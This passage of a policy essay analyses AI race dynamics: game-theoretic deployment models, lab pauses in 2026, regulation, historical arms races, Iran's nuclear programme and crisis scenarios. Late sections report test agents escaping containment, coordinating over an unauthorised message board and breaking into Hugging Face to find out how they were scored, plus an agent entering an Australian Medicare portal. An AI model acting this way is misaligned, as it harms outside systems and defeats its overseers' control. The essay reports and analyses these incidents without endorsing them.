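In another version, the danger disappears only if every lab stops, because one careless project is enough to cause the disaster. Stopping then makes sense for a lab only if the chance that all the others will stop is at least *c*/*b*. If *c*/*b* is one half and the lab has a single rival, it needs to be at least 50% confident that the rival will stop. With four rivals who decide independently, it needs to be at least 84% confident in each of them.

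### A bigger disaster that deters nobody

In the climate game, players who stood to lose more had better reason to hold back. A model that first appeared in December 2025 reaches a much bleaker conclusion about AI. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system does what its makers intended and is worth *V*, of which the other player gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each player *D*. The expected payoffs are

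deploying first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

following: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is. But deploying first has a positive expected payoff only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Players in this region deploy even though they expect a loss, because they expect a larger loss if the rival goes first.

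Suppose the chance of a safe system is one half, deployment costs 10, the winner takes everything and a safe AGI is worth 60.

| | Disaster costs 100 | Disaster costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from deploying first | −30 | −80 |
| Payoff from following | −50 | −100 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 20 | 20 |
| Suicide region (values of AGI) | 20 to 120 | 20 to 220 |

Doubling the harm from a disaster doesn't change the incentive to deploy, but it doubles the width of the suicide region. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. The harm from a nuclear war then counts only against attacking, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

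The result gets worse if a player trusts itself more than it trusts its rival. Suppose it thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and the rival's only 40%. Its advantage from deploying first is then 30 if the loss from a disaster is 100, and 40 if the loss is 200, so the people who fear a catastrophe most would have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan points out that three founders of frontier labs, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, have defended their part in the race with similar arguments.

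### Where the model is fragile

The cancellation depends on assuming that the rival will certainly deploy if the player waits. Tan defends this assumption by saying that the model describes a race already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues at RAND modelled the choice to start one. But companies in a race can still doubt what their competitors will do, and a small doubt changes the answer.

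Suppose the rival deploys with probability *r*, and nothing happens if both wait. If a disaster means a loss of 100, the expected payoff is −50*r* for waiting and −30 for deploying, so waiting is better if *r* is below 60%. If the loss is 200, waiting is better if *r* is below 80%. A larger disaster therefore encourages waiting, unless the player is sure its rival will deploy.

Tan also assumes that the danger is the same whoever deploys. Tan lets safety improve with research time, but compares leading and following at the same date. If one player held back, its rival might feel less pressure and spend another year on safety. Suppose that year cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 40%. Waiting would then be the better choice if a disaster meant a loss of more than 200, even if the rival were certain to deploy eventually.

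The winner-takes-all assumption fits companies less well than states. A state might fear that a rival's AGI would end its independence, but a company that comes second in its own country can still sell its models. In the example, if the second player could expect 40% of the value, racing would begin only once AGI was worth 100, rather than 20. With equal shares, neither player would gain by going first. Tan therefore recommends "windfall clauses", agreements to share the profits of AGI.

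The model is best read as a warning about what happens when everyone believes the race can't be stopped. That belief causes much of the harm, and a credible way to constrain the other players would weaken it.

### The pauses of 2026

Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that frightens everyone, will not slow the race by itself. In 2026, AI agents at several labs escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems, which partly tested this prediction. Altman said the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, forced OpenAI to pause some training.

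On July 28, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories sought the ability to slow down later, without promising to do so now. OpenAI likewise placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future" in a statement reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

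Three weeks later, on August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards, while other work continued. Anthropic didn't follow. Days earlier, it had pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that it didn't need to pause while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) used the language of Chicken in its headline but reported that neither company was stopping.

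OpenAI's second announced pause went further. On September 20, one of its agents got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its newest models, and stopped running them with outside tools. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers were unaffected, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI also delayed the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). OpenAI later said the pause ended on October 1, after eleven days.

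There is no public sign that another lab stopped because OpenAI had. Anthropic halted some non-essential training and moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work, but it was responding to its own incidents. Altman had raised the idea of a joint pause at a staff meeting earlier in September. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement with rival labs might be difficult.

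Anthropic announced its largest delay on November 30, when Amodei said the company would begin pretraining its next generation of models in January instead of November. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research on future models. Google showed no sign of doing the same. The day before Amodei's announcement, its AI division, Google DeepMind, had credited self-improvement for a leap in the abilities of its Gemini models.

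These pauses count against the strongest form of Tan's prediction, because frightening incidents did lead companies to slow down. But the pauses fit the rest of the model fairly well. OpenAI's own agents had caused the trouble, so much of the embarrassment fell on OpenAI alone, and harm to one company does not cancel out the way shared harm does. The pauses were also short, and the companies took them one at a time.

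Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic's shares still rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it is a reason to doubt that shareholders always punish restraint.

### One government over all of them

Unlike rival states, rival firms in one country share a government that can bind them all. In the example with five labs, no lab gains by stopping alone, but a law that stopped all five would leave each better off by 12.6. The labs also wouldn't need to trust one another, since the government could inspect each lab and punish any that cheated.

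A law also avoids a problem with a pact among the companies. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, because such agreements usually harm customers. When some proposed an exemption for a slowdown, The Patriot Post's opinion piece *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accused them of trying to form a cartel.

Amodei made the case for legislation in September and set out the details on November 30. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, summarise the proposals:

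- mandatory risk assessments and independent audits
- outside evaluators working inside the labs
- government power to block training or releases
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one.

The last proposal is four to six times as long as the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted by itself. The comparison is rough, because Amodei describes the 14-day wait as an experiment that may grow. Still, the difference fits a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a company will accept more restraint if its rivals have to accept it too.

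OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, with labs required to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

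Tan's main remedy also needs a government. A company would have to deposit money before deploying AGI and would forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the deposit should be twice the cost of the disaster to each player, or 200 if that cost is 100. But Tan's formula applies the penalty only when the system turns out to be unsafe. If the company forfeited the deposit for any uncertified deployment, as Tan's text proposes, 100 would be enough in the earlier example. Tan accepts that no company could deposit the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still discourage haste. A court or regulator can impose such a penalty on a company far more easily than anyone could on a great power.

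### The charge of regulatory capture

Some people doubt that the companies are asking for rules in good faith. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. He argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a large lab with a single family of models can absorb, but that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

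That objection is strong against rules that cover every model but much weaker against rules that cover only frontier models. Training a frontier model often costs more than $100 million, so the price of an audit would rarely keep a company from competing. But exempting smaller models worries safety advocates, because anyone can download some of them and remove the safeguards.

Leading companies could also benefit from a rule that makes every lab wait equally long between generations, because the one in front would stay in front. Churchill's naval holiday offered Britain the same advantage. This gives Amodei's competitors a reason to examine the details of his proposal, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong. Anthropic also delayed its own model before any law required it to, which is hard to explain if its only aim was to burden others.

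Washington has not used its power. The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, under which they police themselves. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a cold reception for the proposals outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders have called for legislation, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill would have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation.

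Opponents can fairly object that an American law would not bind Chinese labs. How much that matters depends on the length of the delay. A single six-week delay matters a great deal between American companies a few months apart, but less against a Chinese lag that CAISI put at about eight months. Repeated waits would add up. A company that produced two generations a year could lose as much as four to six months annually if it waited 60 to 90 days for each. The real loss would be smaller, because its staff and older models would keep working during each wait. China would also have less to copy from American models. Such waits could probably begin without an agreement with Beijing, but they would be harder to keep up for years.

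### Companies that shape what states do

Companies help to decide what governments want, so governments are not neutral in this competition. Rendall and colleagues describe how the idea of a race with China has taken hold in Washington, and cite *When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu and others. Its full title calls technology actors "power brokers" in the US–China "AI race". The phrase suits these companies because they have the technical knowledge that officials need, and they gain or lose a great deal from export controls, safety rules and public spending.

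Companies use the rivalry with China to argue for quite different aims. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a case for building faster when he stressed the importance of measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Amodei has used the rivalry to argue for tighter controls. The blogger Simon Willison recounts that he has warned about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than America's while calling for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, have disagreed about China and open-source AI all year, according to Parekh.

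Such lobbying can make the rivalry between states look fiercer than it is. A company that wants lighter rules has a reason to tell Washington that China is about to catch up, whether or not it is. Officials in Beijing who hear the same claims may take them for American strategy. In 1909, arms firms helped supply the evidence for a naval scare that they stood to profit from. AI companies are better placed to influence policy than those firms were, because AI models are harder for outsiders to count than battleships.

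The companies' influence has limits. The Trump administration has resisted the rules that several of the largest labs now request. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that lawmakers and White House officials were coming to see the industry's leaders as a political liability. The companies also want different things, so a government can often find one that supports what it already prefers.

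Chinese companies answer to their government more directly than American ones do. China's intelligence law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and since 2023 companies have had to register many public AI services with regulators. The authorities can also act suddenly. In November 2020 they halted the share listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. An American president would normally need a law to intervene in an AI lab in a comparable way, and would probably face a challenge in court.

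But a government that could stop its companies isn't necessarily directing them. DeepSeek and Moonshot compete for users and publish their models, as private companies elsewhere do. An American official who treats every Chinese release as a decision by Beijing will overestimate how much Beijing is planning, and Chinese officials could make the same mistake about OpenAI.

The difference matters most for an agreement between the two governments, since each would have to make its own companies comply. Beijing could probably do so by order, but Washington might first need Congress to pass a law, and until then a president's promise on behalf of American labs would carry less weight. Compliance might be easier to check in the United States, where in 2026 labs announced their pauses and disclosed many of their failures, and their employees argued in public about whether to slow down. An outsider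 would have more trouble confirming that a Chinese lab had quietly obeyed an order to stop.

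## How slow races turn into acute crises

Governments can interrupt an AI race at any point, by threat or by force, so any slow race can become a crisis. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the usual model of long-run restraint, leaves this out. Fearon has pointed out that in such a model arms never accumulate and neither state can attack the other. In practice, a government may tolerate a rival's small steps for decades and then suddenly refuse to accept the next one. The history of arms races gives some idea of when and why this happens.

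### The dangerous moments in a race

*Arms Races* (Huntington, 1958) covers thirteen races that began between 1840 and 1946 and identifies two dangerous moments, one at the start, before the two sides get used to each other's increases, and one just before military superiority changes hands. A state that is losing its lead can look for allies or build more weapons, and neither choice makes war certain. It can also attack while it is still ahead, or do nothing for years and then rearm in a panic. Huntington thought that either of these made war almost inevitable. In the second case, the side that has just pulled ahead will mistake its rival's sudden rearmament for preparation to attack, and will want to fight before it loses its gains.

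He expected a race to become safer if it lasted beyond its opening phase. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the article in 1987, its editor added a table showing how each race had ended. The five that led to war lasted about five years on average, the three that ended in arms control about eleven, and the four that petered out about twenty. The nuclear race between the superpowers was still going on.

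These figures are only weak evidence that long races are safer. War cuts a race short, so a race that leads to war is less likely to become long. Four of the five also ended in the same war, the Second World War.

Huntington considered races over new technology safer than races over numbers. In November 1859 France launched an armoured steam warship, thirteen months before Britain did. By May 1861 France had 15 of these ironclads built or under construction, and Britain had seven. France kept at least parity until 1865, but a year later Britain led by 19 to 13. Superiority at sea had changed hands twice without a war. Britain had the larger industry and could expect to recover, which made waiting easier. A government that thinks a lead in AI would be permanent lacks that reason to wait.

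### Counting wars

Later researchers used much larger samples. Most studied disputes in which a state threatened or used force, and compared how often these became wars with and without an arms race beforehand. The political scientist Miller (2025) lists the counts from three well-known studies and adds a new one.

| Study | Disputes | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|---|
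| Wallace, 1979 | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller, 2025 | 2,324 | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Michael Wallace's result was far too strong. He never published his measure of arms races, nobody could reproduce it, and much of his evidence came from counting each pair of countries in the two world wars separately. Paul Diehl corrected for such problems and found no clear link between arms races and war. His percentages were similar to those in later studies, but with only 13 arms races in his sample, he could not rule out chance.

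Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried several measures of arms races on several sets of disputes and found a link between arms races and escalation every time. Leaving out the contested cases from the world wars made little difference. She also found that many of the disputes that both Wallace and Diehl had counted as arms races without escalation involved countries that were at war with each other within five years.

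In a new count, Miller looks at confrontations between strategic rivals and classifies one as a war if at least 1,000 people died. He is still refining his measure of military build-ups, but his result is close to Sample's. A confrontation was about 2.6 times as likely to become a war if both sides had been building up their forces. But about four in five of the confrontations that followed a mutual build-up stopped short of war, and 180 of the 200 wars had no such build-up before them.

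The 21% figure applies only once two states are already in a military confrontation, so it is not the chance that an AI race will end in war. The United States and China have not had a military confrontation over AI.

### Does hostility cause both?

Countries that expect to fight buy weapons, so hostility could cause both the arms race and the war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample by calling for tests that could distinguish a direct link between arms races and war from a spurious one.

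A made-up example shows how serious the problem is. Suppose bitter rivals have 100 disputes and other countries have 500. The bitter rivals are racing in 75 of theirs, and 24% of their disputes become wars whether they are racing or not. The other countries are racing in 25 of theirs, and 4% become wars either way. Altogether, 19 of the 100 disputes with a race become wars (19%), compared with 25 of the 500 without one (5%). That gap is as wide as Miller's, although racing has no effect.

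Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with part of this objection. They studied only strategic rivals, from 1816 to 1993, and identified arms races without looking at whether a dispute followed. Earlier studies had started from disputes, so they could not count the times when an arms race prevented one. Gibler and colleagues found that arms races were associated with more disputes and more wars, with no sign of deterrence. But differences in how hostile rivals were to each other could still explain some of the link. In 2011 Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl took the objection further by studying arms races as part of a rivalry instead of as a separate cause of war. Nioutsikos attributes the stalemate in this research to the difficulty of capturing governments' motives, which distinguish a real race from two build-ups that happen to coincide.

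*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), a study of 161 countries over 75 years, seems to contradict all this. It found that a 12% rise in a country's military spending, the size of an average yearly change, did not make conflict more likely in the next two or three years. Ten years later, it made conflict about 2% less likely relative to the average. Countries were in conflict in 26% of the years studied, so this is a fall to about 25.5%.

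The contradiction is smaller than it looks because most of the conflicts were civil wars, and a race involves more than one country's budget. When Benmelech and Monteiro looked at pairs of countries, they found no significant effect on direct conflict. They found a decline only when they also counted indirect conflict, such as helping the other country's enemies, and that sample contained just 61 conflicts.

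Racing probably adds some danger to a relationship that is already hostile, though nobody has measured how much. The counts also show little about how a race affects leaders' reasoning once a crisis has begun, and July 1914 is more useful for that.

### The closing window in July 1914

In the spring of 1914, the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years. Moltke doubted that Germany could win after that and wanted to fight while it still had a chance, according to Jagow's later recollection. Russia was planning a much larger army by 1917 and building railways that would carry troops to the border faster.

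This forecast did not require a war that summer. But on June 28 an assassin killed the heir to the Austrian throne, and a week later Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia. Leaders who had been thinking years ahead soon had to make decisions within hours. Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept its demands, and on July 31 Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stop mobilising its army.

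An article in Military Strategy Magazine attributes the arms race before 1914 to the strategies that the great powers had chosen. It disputes the common view that fear of losing the race drove Germany's promise to Austria-Hungary and its attack on France in August 1914. Fear of Russia's growth was not enough by itself to cause a war, since Europe had got through crises in 1911 and 1912 during the same race. Stevenson's *Land Armaments in Europe, 1860-1914* compares the last build-up before 1914 with one from 1866 to 1870, which ended in the Franco-Prussian War, and one from 1887 to 1893, which did not lead to a war between the great powers.

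Leaders who think they are running out of time to stop a rival are less willing to let a crisis pass, even if the crisis is not about AI. If leaders in Beijing or Washington believed their rival would have superintelligence within two years, they might go to war over a collision at sea or a dispute over Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips.

### Iran's small steps

Iran's nuclear programme is the closest precedent for an AI race that turns violent. Iran advanced gradually, gave a civilian reason for its work, and hid some of it. This slow build-up was itself the target, first of years of sabotage and then of bombing by other states.

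In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a plant at Natanz to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that reactors and bombs use. Stephen N R notes in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, while weapons-grade uranium is about 90%. Iran suspended enrichment in 2003 during talks with Britain, France and Germany, and resumed it in 2006. The UN Security Council told Iran to stop and imposed sanctions when it refused. In 2009 Western leaders revealed a second plant, deep inside a mountain at Fordow.

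| Date | Highest enrichment level | Stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| April 2006 | 3.5% | Very small |
| February 2010 | Almost 20% | About 2 tonnes, nearly all below 5% |
| January 2016 | 3.67% | No more than 300 kg |
| November 2021 | 60% | 17.7 kg at 60%, plus larger amounts at lower levels |
| February 2025 | 60% | 274.8 kg at 60%, plus larger amounts at lower levels |
| June 2025 | 60% | 440.9 kg at 60%, plus larger amounts at lower levels |
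| November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

By the usual measure of enrichment work, uranium at 60% is about 99% of the way to weapons grade, so the last stretch is shorter than the 60% figure suggests. A working bomb also takes further engineering.

The low figures for 2016 came from an agreement Iran signed in July 2015 with the United States and five other powers. It limited enrichment to 3.67% and the stockpile to 300 kg for fifteen years, removed about two-thirds of Iran's enrichment centrifuges, and gave inspectors wide access. American officials estimated that it lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb from two or three months to a year. The 3.67% and 300 kg limits worked because both sides had agreed to them and inspectors could measure compliance, not because either was a natural stopping point.

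President Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance. Iran waited a year and then broke its limits in a series of announced steps about two months apart, each too small to justify a war.

### Lines that Iran avoided or passed

In September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. He said others had to stop Iran before it had enough uranium enriched to 20% to make a weapon, which experts put at about 240 kg. Iran kept enriching but turned some of the material into reactor fuel, which kept its usable stock below the limit. Altman and Miller's work on red lines describes gaps like this. By August 2022 Iran had more than 300 kg enriched to 20% and a growing stock at 60%, and no country had bombed it.

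American presidents had set their red line later, at an actual weapon. In March 2025 the director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran was not building one. The use of force therefore came long after Iran had crossed Israel's 2012 red line, but before American intelligence agencies thought Iran had reached Washington's.

Sabotage did not resolve the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme either. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and two days later Iran announced that it would enrich to 60% for the first time. These attacks delayed the programme without starting a war, as supporters of MAIM would hope. But the 2021 attack also gave Iran an occasion for its largest step towards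 weapons-grade uranium.

### What brought the bombing

Israel attacked on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22 with strikes on Natanz, Fordow and a site at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later.

Several deadlines had arrived at once. Trump had given Iran about sixty days to reach a new agreement, and Israel attacked on the sixty-first, with another round of talks due that weekend. On June 12 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, declared Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit it on June 13, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but the bombing began first.

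None of these events explains the decision, because Netanyahu said afterwards that he had ordered preparations in November 2024. Israel said that Iran had enough material for nine bombs and had secretly begun turning it into weapons. The second claim went beyond what American intelligence agencies had said in March. The stockpile did grow fast, by 166 kg between February and June, or about one bomb's worth a month.

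But the stock of 60% uranium had been growing since 2021. In late 2024, the harm Israel could expect from attacking fell. Israel had crippled Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran relied on to retaliate, and had damaged Iran's air defences in an air strike that October. Iran could eventually rebuild both. The stockpile gave Israel a reason to attack, but Iran's temporary weakness best explains the timing. In Powell's terms, a war would now destroy a smaller fraction of the prize, so a smaller shift in power was enough to justify one.

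A government that watches only how far its rival has advanced could therefore miss the danger, which also depends on how easily someone could stop the advance and how long that will remain true. In AI, a new cyber weapon or a better missile defence could make it easier to stop a rival, as Israel's victories did in 2024.

### What the strikes did to visibility

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but other governments now know less about what remains. Reuters reports that Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. The IAEA does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. It also cannot verify what happened to the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which the agency's director had warned could yield up to ten bombs.

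War resumed in 2026 between Iran and the two countries that had bombed it. In November Iran said inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended. It also told the UN nuclear agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under threat of attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). A deputy foreign minister suggested the inspectors might be collecting evidence on how well American bombs had worked. A former official said Iran might enrich uranium to 90% for propulsion systems, though this was not a government decision. Stephen N R finds no verified evidence that Iran has used the gap in inspections to move closer to a bomb.

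In Debs and Monteiro's model, such poor visibility encourages attacks without evidence. The 2025 strikes destroyed machines and buildings and also removed most of the information that might have made another strike unnecessary.

### Where Iran differs from an AI race

Open bombing of data centres is much less likely than the bombing of Natanz was, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike, while Iran could not threaten its attackers with destruction. Sabotage is easier to imagine, and Iran experienced it for years before the war.

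The 2025 attacks also differ from an AI race in which rivals compete for something none of them has. The United States already had nuclear weapons, and most experts believe that Israel did too. A government that attacked a rival's AI project would probably have one of its own, with data centres vulnerable to the same kind of attack. That would give both sides a reason for restraint that Israel did not have.

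Inspectors could weigh Iran's enriched uranium for most of those two decades. AI has no agreed measure like enrichment percentage, and no international agency inspects data centres. Developers can also store copies of a model in several places. Chips are the closest equivalent to centrifuges, since a country that loses them may need years to replace them. But banks, hospitals and shops also rely on chips, whereas losing Natanz did little harm to Iran's civilian economy.

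Time may be the most important difference. In the almost 23 years between the exposure of Natanz and the strikes, other governments tried sanctions, sabotage and a detailed agreement. If AI research speeds up sharply, governments may have to decide whether to use force before they have tried much else.

### When a trailing state stops waiting

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from what supporters of an American race to superintelligence believe. If superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and other governments know this, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. It might use cyber weapons, or launch a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, hoping to avoid a wider war.

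On these assumptions, a state can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals do not understand what is at stake, do not know about the project, or believe they can still win. China today probably believes it can still win, since it trails by only months. Katzke and Futerman add that gradual progress is unlikely to bring a decisive advantage, because other states could keep pace.

Danger would then rise when the trailing state gives up hope of catching up, which could happen without any public event. A larger lead helps the United States in ordinary competition, but it could make an attack more tempting to Beijing if Beijing believed the lead was about to become permanent. Burdette and Demelash at RAND still consider a preventive attack unlikely, and Katzke and Futerman do not claim to show that their starting assumptions are true.

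They are more hopeful about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. That seems doubtful while the same companies use the same kinds of chips for both. It would become more plausible if governments moved the work into separate, secret facilities, but by then the race would already be much more dangerous.

### Another October 1962?

In *The Scramble*, a 2026 essay, the emergency begins when the president becomes extremely worried that people will lose control of superintelligence and calls the heads of the AI companies and the top security advisers to the White House. No other state has attacked or even made a threat. The writer expects this moment to feel much more like the Cuban missile crisis than like the talks on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took three years, followed by two more before the treaty took effect.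 A small group would make the main decisions quickly, with poor information about China and under pressure from competing factions.

In the essay's timetable, an initial scramble of two to four weeks produces an interim deal with China, which gives governments about three months. That deal might put strict limits on the largest data centres. Spies, satellites and inspectors would check compliance, since the government would not have time to learn to trust complicated new technology. The president could do most of this without Congress. Governments would use the three months to prepare a lasting agreement that included other countries.

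The writer estimates that fewer than 100 people work full-time on verifying limits on advanced AI, and would not be surprised if the number grew a hundredfold or more after a scramble. On this timetable, work on elaborate methods can therefore wait, but work on anything a president could use in the first weeks should start now.

This is a reasonable account of how leaders might behave, and it matches Hermann's expectations and the RAND exercise on AGI. It also partly fits the history of arms control. In the summer of 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on a partial ban on nuclear tests after less than two weeks of talks in Moscow. Fear left over from the Cuban missile crisis probably helped. But the three governments had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958, so they already knew each other's positions and where the difficulties lay.

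The Iran nuclear talks are a better test of the plan to begin with an interim deal. In November 2013, Iran and six powers signed a six-month deal to give themselves time to negotiate a permanent one. They had to extend it more than once, and the final agreement came about twenty months after the first, even though inspectors had understood the technology for decades. An interim deal on AI could still be worth having, but three months looks far too short, and both sides would need to know in advance what happens when it expires.

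The comparison with the Cuban missile crisis is weakest on how the crisis starts. Kennedy had photographs of the missiles, and after his broadcast Khrushchev knew what the dispute was about. In the essay, the emergency begins when Washington changes its mind about the danger, and Beijing may not agree. Chinese leaders who saw no new danger could easily take the proposal for an attempt to freeze the American lead. Unless the president added a threat, they would see only an ordinary negotiation, while Washington saw an acute crisis.

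The writer's own estimates also make the China deal less urgent than the timetable implies. The writer estimates that China is about six months behind the American frontier and would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where the United States had stopped. A three-month pause would use less than a third of that time. Washington could therefore begin the pause alone and negotiate under less time pressure, as long as it trusted the estimates.

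People who expect a long, diffuse contest can point out that no emergency meeting of this kind has happened, and the essay concedes that none looks imminent. If progress is gradual, a president may never be more frightened one day than the day before. But a contest that is diffuse for ten years could still be decided in three weeks of the eleventh. Two episodes in 2026 looked like the possible start of such a crisis.

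### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The testing organisation METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

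OpenAI called the episode a warning shot, but it did not become a crisis between states, because the victim was a company, no government had ordered the attack, and OpenAI admitted responsibility. American institutions could deal with the consequences, and California sued in November. No foreign leader faced a deadline or a risk of fighting.

A less famous case came closer to a crisis. In June an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Australia is an American ally, so its leaders had little reason to suspect an attack by the US government.

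The same accident could have gone differently if the agents had entered the network of a Chinese power company or military supplier. Beijing would have seen an intrusion from American computers that looked much like the work of state hackers. The true explanation, that hundreds of test agents had escaped and were looking for a scoring system, would have sounded like a poor excuse, especially after three months of silence. The incidents of 2026 stayed manageable at least partly because of who the victims happened to be.

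### The cryptography findings

The second episode involved governments much more directly. In early December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it. The labs had told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

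These unpublished findings concern encryption that people use now. They are separate from the results Anthropic published on November 30, which concern newer encryption meant to resist quantum computers. A panel of cryptographers found that the published results do not break the American standards. American officials urged a faster move to newer methods but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The two labs did not announce a pause in their joint statement on December 5. They said they had restricted access to the unpublished findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

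Unlike most steps in AI research, this one had an obvious and sudden military value. A state that can read its rival's messages gains an advantage that the rival may not notice. Yet no other government has publicly treated the news as an emergency. One reason is that outsiders do not know what the labs found, so they cannot tell whether their own systems are at risk. The labs also told the public that a problem existed, which gives other countries a chance to replace vulnerable systems. And a government that fears for its secrets can change its encryption without attacking anyone.

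The calm may not last, because the news is only days old. Replacing encryption throughout a large government takes years, and doing so doesn't protect messages that a rival has already collected. If Beijing concluded that the NSA wanted to keep the weaknesses for its own use, the request for secrecy would look more like an attempt to keep a weapon than like caution. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has argued against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. If she is right, Chinese researchers may find the same weaknesses soon. That would reduce any American advantage, but it would also give each government reason to fear, without being able to check, that the other was already reading its messages.

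## Which lessons from crises still hold for a slow AI race

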